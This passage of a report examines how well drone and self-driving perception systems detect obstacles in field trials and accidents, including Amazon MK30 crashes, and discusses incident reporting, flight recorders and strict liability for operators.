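The sensors also made different errors in position. The camera's errors in horizontal direction varied by less than a degree, but its distance errors varied by about 225 metres. The radar's errors varied by about 9 degrees and 12 metres. NRC Canada sees a case for combining the two. On average, the camera first reported an aircraft at 1.1 kilometres and the radar at 2 kilometres. The camera's reports came an average of 22 seconds before the predicted collision, with a standard deviation of 14 seconds, so an avoidance manoeuvre planned around the average will often be too late. In an earlier test on a drone with a 22-foot wingspan, NASA found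 that a lightweight radar's range was too short for detect and avoid.

Even these trials left out some hard cases, such as an intruder flying out of a low sun, because their safety rules required the pilots to see each other before they came within one nautical mile. A typing error in the Echodyne radar's settings spoiled its data from three days of flying. Fortem, which made the other radar, asked NRC Canada not to publish that radar's detailed results after connection and configuration problems. Published field trials may therefore overstate how well the equipment performs.

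Human pilots are the usual comparison, and they miss many aircraft. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from ASSURE, an FAA-funded university research group, describes flights in which student pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and called out any aircraft they saw. The students did not know the real purpose of the flights.

| Observer | Intruder | Found | Average distance when first found |
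|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Above the horizon | 57 of 59 | 1.1 km |
| Camera | Below the horizon | 0 of 18 | none found |
| Radar | All positions | 39 of 49 | 2.0 km |
| Student pilots | Light aeroplane | 55 of 60 | 2.5 km |
| Student pilots | Helicopter | 33 of 79 | 1.4 km |
| Student pilots | Drone with an 18-foot wingspan | 22 of 50 | 0.6 km |

The students usually flew about 150 metres higher than the intruder, so they were looking for it against the ground. They found 55 of 60 aeroplanes in roughly the situation where the camera found nothing, but they were overtaking those aeroplanes slowly and had a long time to look. They found only 6 of the 24 helicopters that approached head-on. A camera from 2022 probably did at least as well as a pilot at finding aircraft against the sky, but it did much worse against the ground, a difference that a single average for either the camera or the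 pilot would hide.

Some researchers report a close match between simulation and flight. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-only avoidance system that was tested for about 80 hours at two outdoor sites, against other drones at closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres an hour. The team had first run the same onboard computer on images from a detailed simulation, and avoidance performance was similar in both settings. This is encouraging evidence that simulation can predict performance in ordinary encounters. But the avoidance software acts only while the vision system is reporting an intruder, so its safety guarantee does not cover aircraft the vision system never detects.

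Microphones avoid the problem of hills and haze because they don't need a clear line of sight. Zipline (2022), a drone delivery company, announced an acoustic system with a range of up to 2,000 metres. According to sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), the company tested it in tens of thousands of encounters with hired pilots. SARA's *PANCAS Final Report* (2022) concludes from flight tests and simulation that another acoustic system, fitted to a small fixed-wing drone, met the ASTM standard for detect and avoid. These are the makers' own findings, and a maximum range is a best case that doesn't show how many aircraft the system misses.

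Sound also takes time to reach the drone. An aircraft 2,000 metres away and closing at 85 metres a second comes about 500 metres nearer before its noise arrives. Quiet aircraft are even harder to detect, and a paraglider without a motor may make almost no noise.

Some evidence shows how accuracy falls with distance, though it comes from detecting drones by sound on a battlefield. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports that a recording with a drone scored higher than one without 97.2% of the time for close and medium-distance flights, and 93.8% of the time for distant ones. People had judged the distances by ear, so the result cannot be converted to a range in metres.

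### Two readings of the evidence

Optimists can argue that most of these failures come from gaps in the training data, which developers fill once they find them. Training on simulated night images nearly tripled the night score on real runways. Bougacha and colleagues got better results by mixing five image sources, and their model found far more runways near the edge of the approach path after they added examples from just outside it. Flight trials also reveal weaknesses to fix, as they did for Iris Automation's camera. Software updates can then improve drones already in service.

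Pessimists can answer that each of these repairs addressed a condition someone had already identified, and the low-light experiment supports them. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors with copies of the images darkened to the two milder levels. At the strongest level, which was not included in the training, the detectors then found between 6% and 19% of people instead of none. But on the real night images, one retrained detector found only 4 of 759 people, up from 2. Another became noticeably worse in 17 of 24 conditions unrelated to low light.

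A simple calculation also supports the pessimists. Suppose there are 1,000 rare conditions, each of which occurs in one encounter in 100,000 and causes the network to miss until the developers have seen it once and fixed it. Together they cause a miss in 1% of encounters. A campaign of 10,000 encounters would reveal about 95 of them, and fixing those would leave the miss rate at about 0.9%. After 100,000 encounters it would still be nearly 0.4%. More data always helps in this example, but ten times as many encounters removes only about 60% of the misses that remain after the first 10,000.

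The evidence so far suggests that laboratory performance predicts field reliability in conditions that developers can name, photograph and test, but that their list of conditions will never be complete. Laboratory results can therefore justify flying in specified weather against specified backgrounds. They give much weaker support to a claim that a detector misses fewer than one aircraft in 10,000, because at that rate rare, untested conditions may account for most of the misses.

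### What test ranges and flight data would have to show

Hella Bolck, a lecturer at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, thinks too little is known about how systems based on probability behave in extreme situations. Bolck and colleagues present LINA, their Swiss test facility, as part of the solution. It has indoor halls where motion-capture cameras track a drone's exact position, and an outdoor range at an airfield in Winterthur. They mainly argue that shared instruments and procedures would make results comparable. Without common standards for test areas, it is hard to use evidence from one site at another. They also accept that statistical testing can describe typical performance but miss the rare failures that matter most in aviation.

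Common test methods are beginning to appear. BSI's *Experiment results on test methods for detection and avoidance DAA systems* describes tests for drones that combine radar with optical sensors. But range tests that only confirm that a drone avoids an aircraft in good weather will not settle whether laboratory performance predicts reliability in the field.

In a better experiment, the developers would freeze the network and use their laboratory images to predict its miss rate per encounter for each combination of background, light and type of intruder. Testers at the range would then fly instrumented aircraft at the drone in those conditions and in others they had kept secret from the developers. Accurate predictions in both sets of conditions would strongly support the view that laboratory performance predicts reliability in the field. If the predictions held only in the conditions the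 developers had listed, laboratory performance would be of little use for predicting reliability in other conditions.

NRC Canada completed 80 encounters in 14.7 flight hours. Showing that newer camera software misses fewer than 5% of aircraft below the horizon would take 59 encounters without a miss, or about 11 hours at that rate. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of twenty combinations would take roughly 6,000 encounters, or around 1,100 hours. That is a lot of flying for a start-up, but several manufacturers could share the cost by mounting their sensors on the same aircraft, as in the Canadian trials.

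Assessing reliability in rare conditions requires records from ordinary service, but misses are hard to notice there. One solution is to fit the drone with a radio receiver and compare the camera system's detections with the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Any aircraft that passed undetected within the camera's expected range would count as a miss, and engineers could review the footage to find out why.

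They could then estimate how much remains undiscovered. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next miss will have a new cause is:

chance of a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once ÷ total misses recorded

If 60 of the first 200 misses had causes that appeared only once, about 30% of future misses would come from causes nobody had seen. If the fleet then recorded 2,000 misses and still only 60 had one-off causes, the figure would fall to 3%, which would support the optimists. If 600 had one-off causes, it would still be 30%. Operators would have to pool their records to collect this many misses, including those they would rather keep private. Paragliders would be missing from the records unless their pilots carried trackers, so test ranges would have to stage encounters with them.

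## What the accident record shows

The best-documented series of delivery-drone crashes involves Amazon's MK30. Investigators have not published evidence that a neural network caused any of them, but several were perception failures, because the drone estimated its height incorrectly or flew into something it should have avoided.

The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane at around 70 miles an hour and drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 4 metres. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes its main recovery action, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". If the drone meets an unexpected obstacle, aircraft or fault, it switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land.

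### Two drones that cut their propellers in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone returning from a practice delivery at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, switched off all six propellers during its landing sequence and fell from 66 metres. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 56 metres. According to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false lidar readings led the software to register a landing, after which it shut down the propellers as designed.

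The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more susceptible to rain, and that light rain was falling. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The accounts differ on what triggered the false readings, but not on the update or the wrong altitude.

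Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that the ground pushed in when it landed. According to Bloomberg's sources, its software registered a landing only if at least two of three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, detected one. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30, which doesn't normally land in customers' gardens. The company called it irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. But the MK27's rule would have caught this fault, because the two prongs would have overridden the lidar.

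A plausibility check might also have caught the false altitude. Even a drone in free fall takes nearly four seconds to drop 66 metres, so software can reject a reading that jumps from 66 metres to zero instantly. This check wouldn't work if the false altitude fell gradually, and the published accounts do not describe how it changed.

Amazon paused commercial deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the drone's software. In a statement quoted by Newstalk 870, the company said the Oregon crashes were "not the primary reason". Amazon had found that dust around Phoenix could also disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved the changes in March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

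OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a machine-written entry in a public register, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction". Nobody has published evidence for that, and ordinary software can calculate altitude from lidar readings without a neural network. The accident better supports using trusted monitors and restarting a drone's flight-hour count after each update. It also supports flight testing, since the fault appeared at a test range rather than above a customer's house. The dust problem is less reassuring, because Amazon discovered it after it had started flying in the desert.

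### A recovery that ended on a cart

Two months later at Pendleton, Amazon tested the safe contingent landing. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above a hovering MK30. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone overhead, descended away from it and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

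The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to the loss of control. Its five-page report does not explain whether the drone failed to detect the cart, or detected it and descended anyway because the other drone had priority. Developers would need to improve the detector in the first case and the rules for choosing between hazards in the second. The report also does not explain why the drone took off again after reaching the ground.

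This accident weakens the case for run-time assurance more than the December crashes strengthen it, at least for drones whose recovery depends on perception. The MK30 detected one hazard correctly, and its response took it into another. However, Amazon had staged the conflict at a test range.

### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Together, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's factual report, and its *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), which covers the second drone, give a fairly precise timeline.

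| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane, about 2 kilometres from the drone base |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data end, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Its data end at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

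Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles each morning and again around midday. The crane went up after the morning scan and stood for nearly two hours before the first collision. The second drone left the base more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended. The NTSB's narrative does not mention when Amazon learned that it had lost a drone, but a rule that stopped launches whenever a drone failed to report would probably have prevented the second crash.

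The first drone recorded an altitude of about 200 feet, but the crane operator put the top of the crane at 197 feet and the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. Either the operator's estimates or the drone's altitude may have been wrong. The second drone's descent was probably a fall after it hit the boom, because it was flying east and its data end east of the crane.

Nothing published shows whether the cameras captured the crane, whether a network detected it, or whether the drones tried to avoid it. Amazon's review found no fault in its systems, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The review's finding is weak evidence that perception worked, since a network can overlook a crane without malfunctioning. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery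 drones in Arizona*, reported the day after the collisions that deliveries would resume the next day, which left very little time to retrain and retest a detector.

The collisions weaken the case for accepting operational limits in place of evidence about the detector. Amazon had planned the route, checked it and presumably flown it many times, but always without the crane, so those flights provided no evidence of how the drone would respond to one. Onboard perception was the remaining protection, and the authority would have needed measurements of its performance against cranes to assess it. The second collision adds little evidence about how often such failures occur, since two identical drones on the same route are likely to fail in the same way.

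### Cables and an apartment building

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers, and Amazon paid for the cable. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB did not.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, and then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed. It lost a propeller, crashed onto a neighbour's garage and got tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the customer, Jim Brennan, told a television station he had noticed the drone was under the wire before it climbed. The FAA opened an investigation, and *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (The Machine Record,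 2026), an entry in a register of robot accidents, lists the NTSB as gathering information.

A cable is hard for a camera to detect because it takes up so few pixels. In a 4,000-pixel, 60-degree camera view, a cable one centimetre thick is about four pixels wide at ten metres and two at twenty. But a drone that has just descended safely can climb back through the same column of air, so investigators will want to know whether this one drifted sideways. If it did, better position-keeping might help as much as a better neural network. Whatever the cause, the repetition suggests that Amazon's response to Waco had not removed the hazard.

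The cause is even less clear for another crash, in early February 2026, when an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A resident's video shows it moving slowly towards the wall before debris falls, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026). Amazon was still looking for the cause when AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reported the crash. A satellite-navigation error, a gust, a control fault or a failure to detect the wall could all fit the video. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) nevertheless lists it as an AI incident, on the grounds that the drone is an AI system and the building was damaged. Such entries can help researchers find accidents, but they don't show what caused them.

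### Two road accidents with better records

Investigators have reconstructed two accidents involving self-driving cars in much more detail. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. Braking hard from 44 miles an hour, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres.

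Uber's software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The human backup was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

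Uber later made its software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, removed the delay, and left Volvo's braking system on. None of these changes required a better neural network. A test that measured only whether the perception system detected a pedestrian in time would have counted this encounter as a success. Herzberg's death is therefore a strong argument for testing the whole vehicle, and for EASA's demand that developers write down the conditions a component must handle.

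In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software classified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over, which dragged her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that her legs had been visible to one of the taxi's cameras. The software had briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one.

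Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was the wrong action here because the car was no longer tracking the person underneath it. Staying put would not have required the car to detect her location.

Pedestrians who cross between junctions are still a concern. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The findings are preliminary.

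### Which part failed

| Part | Where it contributed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Uber and Cruise, probably; the cart, crane, cables and apartment building, possibly | Investigators documented unstable labels at Uber and lost tracking at Cruise; no model outputs are public for any MK30 crash |
| Sensor | The December 2024 crashes | Strong for the false altitude, disputed for the role of rain |
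| Logic that used the output | Uber, Cruise and December 2024; possibly the cart | Strong for the first three |
| Update process | December 2024 | Strong: the NTSB named the update in its probable cause |
| Operating limits | Uber's missing provision for pedestrians; the gap between Amazon's obstacle scans | Strong for both |

The clearest failures on record are in the logic around the sensors and networks. This doesn't prove that learned models are safer than that logic, because causes that are harder to find will appear less often in a table like this one. Engineers can read a rule that delays braking for a second and see its effect, but an investigator needs the original images and the original network to show that the network missed a crane.

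### How often the drones crash

Amazon does not publish matched counts of flights and accidents. After the Michigan crash, a spokesperson said that its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). Kimmins gives the same daily figure, but for deliveries rather than flights.

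Press reports describe two crashes on commercial flights in 2026, in Richardson and Huntington Woods. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes is 0.24 to 7.2. "Hundreds of thousands" of deliveries could mean 200,000 or 900,000.

| Deliveries in 2026 | Estimated crash rate per delivery | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 830,000 |
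| 900,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 3.7 million |

If each delivery takes ten minutes of flying, the estimates correspond to one crash in about 17,000 to 75,000 hours. SORA allows one loss of control in 10,000 hours at level IV and one in 100,000 at level V. The MK30 would therefore meet the level IV limit but not the level V limit, though the ranges are wide enough to reverse either result. If the press missed any crashes, the true rate is higher than estimated.

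It is harder to calculate an accident rate from the crane collisions, because Amazon has published no delivery total for 2025, when they happened, and the two crashes were not independent. FLYING reports that Amazon's rivals Wing and Zipline had together passed 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, but calculating their accident rate would also require a matching list of accidents.

At 6,000 flights a day, Amazon's fleet would make about 2.2 million flights a year. If one flight in 200,000 crashed, that would produce about eleven crashes a year, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of two. Amazon could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its figures, but it would still need to report encounters with cranes, cables and other aircraft separately.

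### Failures that nobody has to report

Under the NTSB's rules, a drone event is an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. The MK30 that hit the cart had an experimental airworthiness certificate, so its crash counted as an accident. The two that hit the crane also suffered substantial damage, but the NTSB classed those events as incidents, probably because the drones were flying under an FAA exemption instead. In Waco, where the damage was minor, the NTSB called the cable strike a "non-action event".

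A separate rule requires pilots of small drones flying under Part 107 to tell the FAA within ten days about a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. In the EU, if a drone needs neither a certificate nor a declaration of its design, reporting is mandatory only when someone dies or is seriously hurt, or when the event involves a crewed aircraft.

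These thresholds are a sensible way to limit paperwork, but they select incidents by outcome. A drone that fails to detect a cable and passes a metre away has the same defect as one that hits it, but the failure may go unnoticed. A drone that falls in a field attracts less attention than one that falls on a garage. Anyone who uses the public record to judge perception therefore sees only the small share of perception failures that ended badly and were witnessed.

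American road-safety rules are stricter in that, since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report many crashes involving automated driving systems, including some that injure nobody. A similar rule for delivery drones could also cover emergency landings and contact with obstacles. Operators could identify near misses to report by reviewing footage from a random sample of flights.

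### What a drone would have to record

The published data on the crane collisions give times, positions and heights, which show where the drones went but not why they failed to avoid the crane. To trace a perception failure, investigators would need the following from the last minute or so of flight:

- the original sensor data, with synchronised times
- everything the network reported, including boxes that the software discarded for low scores
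- the tracks, the planned path and the reason for each manoeuvre
- the state of every monitor and the exact version of the software and weights

With these records, investigators could work through the crane case step by step. If the crane does not appear in the images, they would check the camera or its position. If it appears but the network returned no box, the model missed it. A box with a score just below the threshold would point to the choice of threshold. A steady track with no manoeuvre would point to the planning software. Investigators could also run the same frozen network on the saved images to check that it gives the same outputs.

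Storage is not a serious obstacle. A 12-megapixel camera that records one byte per pixel at thirty frames a second produces about 22 gigabytes a minute. The drone can continuously overwrite older footage and save the last minute after an impact or an emergency landing. Heavy compression would save space but could change the network's output when investigators replay the images. The memory also has to survive a fire. The batteries of both drones in Tolleson burned, though investigators still recovered the flight data.

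Good recordings help only if investigators get them. Cruise had video of its taxi dragging the pedestrian, but its first report to federal regulators omitted the dragging, and the company later paid penalties for incomplete and false reporting. Amazon took part in the NTSB's inquiries, but the board's published reports contain no camera images or network outputs from the MK30. A rule on recording would also have to specify how soon the operator must hand over the data, and to whom.

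## The case for making the operator pay

When a delivery drone crashes onto a garage, the garage's owner has none of the recordings that would show why. Supporters of operator liability think the owner shouldn't need them to get compensation. The company that flew the drone chose the route and decided to fly in that weather. It earns money from every delivery and can buy insurance in advance. It is also fairly easy to find, whereas the firms that supplied the camera, the neural network and the training images may be in three different countries.

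The company can also spread the cost over its customers. Press reports suggest that Amazon's drones crashed about once in 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries in 2026. If the average crash did $20,000 of damage, compensation would cost between 4 and 20 cents per delivery. One death in every 10 million deliveries, compensated at $10 million, would add a dollar per delivery. That is a lot to add to a small order, but if the company doesn't pay, the people under the flight path bear the loss.

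### Strict liability for damage on the ground

Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm even without proof of fault. The victim has to show the damage and its cause, and the defendant can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Lawmakers applied this rule to aircraft long before aircraft used neural networks.

The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), usually called the Rome Convention, makes the operator pay once the victim proves that an aircraft in flight, or something that fell from it, caused the damage. The operator has few defences, such as armed conflict or the victim's own negligence. In exchange, the convention limits the operator's liability, originally to 500,000 gold francs for each person killed or injured, or about $33,000 at the official gold price in 1952.

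Few drone accidents will come under this convention. It covers only aircraft registered in another member country, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*, and most delivery drones fly in their home country. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, lists 51 parties to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*. The United Kingdom signed but never ratified it, Germany and the United States are not on the list, and Canada, Australia and Nigeria joined and later left. Governments agreed on a replacement in 2009, but its entry in the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties*, shows few ratifications and no date of entry into force.

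Under Section 76 of the UK's *Civil Aviation Act 1982*, the owner of an aircraft must pay for damage it causes to people or property on land or water, "without proof of negligence or intention" and with no cap. Leloudas and Bulut, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, add that the only defence is the victim's own negligence, so the owner pays even if a hacker took control of the drone. If a drone lands on a toddler in a British garden, the parents therefore need to prove only that the drone injured the child.

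The British rule makes the owner liable, who may not be the operator. If the owner hires out the drone for more than 14 days and supplies no crew, the hirer becomes liable instead. But a company that rents out a drone for a weekend has to pay for the customer's crash. British law also requires the operator, not the owner, to register, so the first person a victim identifies may not be the one who is liable.

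German law puts the duty to pay on the aircraft's keeper, roughly the person who controls its use and bears its costs, but caps what the keeper owes without proof of fault. A Bundestag paper gives the cap for aircraft under 500 kilograms as 750,000 units of account, or roughly a million US dollars. Austria has the same cap, according to JUSLINE's copy of the statute, *§ 151 LFG Haftungshöchstbeträge*. Caps make insurance easier to price, but a child with a permanent brain injury could need much more than a million dollars, and the family would have to prove fault to get the rest.

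The British rule and the Rome Convention also do not cover harm suffered in the air. A paraglider pilot hit by a drone at 100 metres is not on land or water, and so would probably have to prove negligence or sue the manufacturer. The German provision is worded more broadly. None of these rules covers a pavement robot that knocks someone over, because it is not an aircraft.

### Negligence when nobody was steering

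In the United States, liability for damage on the ground depends on the state. A few states, including New Jersey, make aircraft owners strictly liable by statute. In most states, the victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

When an aircraft with a pilot on board hits a crane, a jury can consider whether a careful pilot would have seen it. A neural network has no legal duty of care, so after a drone crash the victim's lawyer has to find a person or company that made a careless decision earlier. Someone may have launched the drone in fog, chosen a detector known to miss cables, or put off an update that would have fixed the detector.

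The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona show how much can depend on such decisions. If each had injured a bystander, the first victim would have had to argue that Amazon should have scanned for obstacles more often. The second would have had a better case, because Amazon launched the second drone after the first had stopped sending data.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

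B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. If an extra scan costs $40 and would prevent a $200,000 accident once in 2,000 scans, then P × L is $100 and the operator should have made the scan. The victim would need a figure for P, however, and usually only the operator has the records to estimate it.

The victim can also lose under the formula. Suppose the operator bought a detector that met the accepted standard, flew only in the intended conditions and installed every update, but the network still missed a cable. The operator had no affordable precaution left to take, so it was not negligent and owes nothing. Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind don't normally happen when people are careful. But the operator can reply that even a good network misses some objects,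 and this defence is easier to make when less can be guaranteed about how a learned component will perform.

Strict liability avoids this problem, and it also gives companies a reason to drop flights that are not worth their risk. If a careful company doubles its flights, it roughly doubles the number of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The company pays nothing for those accidents under negligence law, but under strict liability its bill doubles too.

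The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make it clearer who is responsible for safety decisions. DLA Piper calls its approach a "corporate responsibility model" because the main responsibility would rest on the company instead of on individuals. According to CSIS, staff would no longer need a traditional pilot certificate, and the company would have to train them. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's drones, while a flight coordinator would watch individual flights. The company, not the FAA, would have to make sure its supervisors were qualified, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*.

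These are duties to the regulator, and state law would still decide who gets compensation. Even so, a victim's lawyer could examine the company's training, staffing and records instead of looking for a pilot to blame. That would be better than what happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, when prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

Part 108 would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft, which could weaken victims' claims against operators. If a drone hit a glider, for example, the drone's operator could argue that the glider pilot had broken the right-of-way rule. In many states, this could reduce or even eliminate the pilot's compensation.

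### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is of little use if the operator can't pay. In the EU, Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 therefore requires aircraft operators to insure against harm to third parties. The minimum cover rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off mass, starting at 750,000 units of account per accident for aircraft under 500 kilograms, which matches the German and Austrian liability caps for aircraft of that size. JUSLINE's *§ 164 LFG Haftpflichtversicherung* reproduces the provision requiring Austrian keepers to insure at least up to their cap.

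The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its aviation authority treats light drones flown for fun as exempt but requires insurance for commercial flights. National law can be stricter. Germany, for example, requires insurance for hobby drones too.

Weight is a poor guide to the harm a drone can do. Leloudas and Bulut cite an estimate by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch that a 1.4-kilogram drone falling from 8 metres could kill someone. A hobbyist's drone well below the weight threshold can therefore kill a bystander and leave the family with a valid claim that the hobbyist can't pay.

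In the United States, Part 107 does not require liability insurance. Delivery companies that fly as licensed air carriers must have it under Department of Transportation rules, but a two-person roof inspection firm generally does not need it unless its state or customers require it. Such a firm is also among the operators most likely to go bankrupt after a serious accident. A victim may have to prove negligence and then find that the defendant cannot pay.

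### The European proposals

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and liability caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. An earlier draft had listed unmanned aircraft among the high-risk systems.

The Parliament defined "operator" broadly, to include both the business that uses the system and a "back-end" operator that keeps control over the technology by supplying data and continuing support. A company that retrains a drone's detector every month might therefore have been liable alongside the delivery company. This would have answered much of the complaint that the delivery company pays for harm caused by a network it doesn't control.

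The Commission chose a weaker rule. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove. Judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. This would have helped someone suing over a pavement robot, but changed little for people on the ground in countries where aircraft liability is already strict.

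The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive and formally withdrew it that October. Leloudas and Bulut say this was because several member states thought their national laws could deal with the issue, and because businesses feared that another layer of liability would discourage innovation and investment. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which concerns manufacturers, went ahead.

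Some researchers think the withdrawn proposal was not strict enough. In a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Under a fault rule, even one with presumptions, victims and companies still argue about what the developers should have done. If one operator is responsible, the victim can be paid before the companies settle their dispute. The Commission has not proposed such a law.

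### The Law Commission's conclusions

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, finished a three-year review of autonomous flight in May 2026. Its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) concludes that the strict liability rules for aircraft will continue to work for drones, with or without a pilot.

The Law Commission wants to keep treating anyone who can intervene during a flight as a remote pilot, even if they supervise many drones and rarely touch the controls. If nobody can intervene, the flight is autonomous and responsibility shifts towards the operator. At present, the operator of an autonomous flight has to assign the remote pilot's duties to someone, which makes little sense when that person could not act on them. The Law Commission would instead require the operator to use a drone that can carry out those duties itself.

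One of those duties is to "avoid any risk of collision with any crewed aircraft". No detector can do this if the duty is read literally. Even under the 2020 ASTM limit, three in ten near collisions with non-broadcasting aircraft can still happen. Regulators will have to state an acceptable miss rate, or every operator of an autonomous drone will be in breach from the first flight.

The review also recommends compulsory flight recorders for autonomous drones, which would help operators and victims show what went wrong. Respondents to the consultation thought that insurance requirements should depend on the risk of the operation instead of the drone's weight or whether the flight is commercial. The Law Commission asks the government to consider this and the extra risk when one pilot controls several drones. It leaves manufacturers' liability to a separate project it began in 2025. The government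 has until May 2027 to respond in full.

### Paying for a model that someone else trained

The strongest objection to operator liability is that many operators can't inspect or correct the network that causes the accident. A surveying company that buys a drone receives the trained network as a sealed file. The company can avoid flying in fog, but it can't find out whether the training images included paragliders, or retrain the network if they didn't.

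Leloudas and Bulut argue that Section 76 makes owners and operators pay for defects that producers created, without any court examining the product. They cite British figures for 2024, when 14 of 54 drone incidents involved the failure of a system or component and 12 involved a lost data link, together 48%. Another 24 involved a loss of control in flight, a category that includes both technical faults and operators' mistakes. The figures show that equipment contributes to accidents, but not that product defects are the main cause. An operator can lose the data link by choosing a bad route, and none of the categories counts a detector's errors separately.

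Supporters reply that the operator can pay the victim and then recover the money from the manufacturer. Section 76 entitles the owner to an indemnity from anyone else legally liable for the same damage, and the Rome Convention also leaves such claims open. Someone still has to explain the neural network to a court, but that burden falls on a company with flight logs and engineers rather than on the victim.

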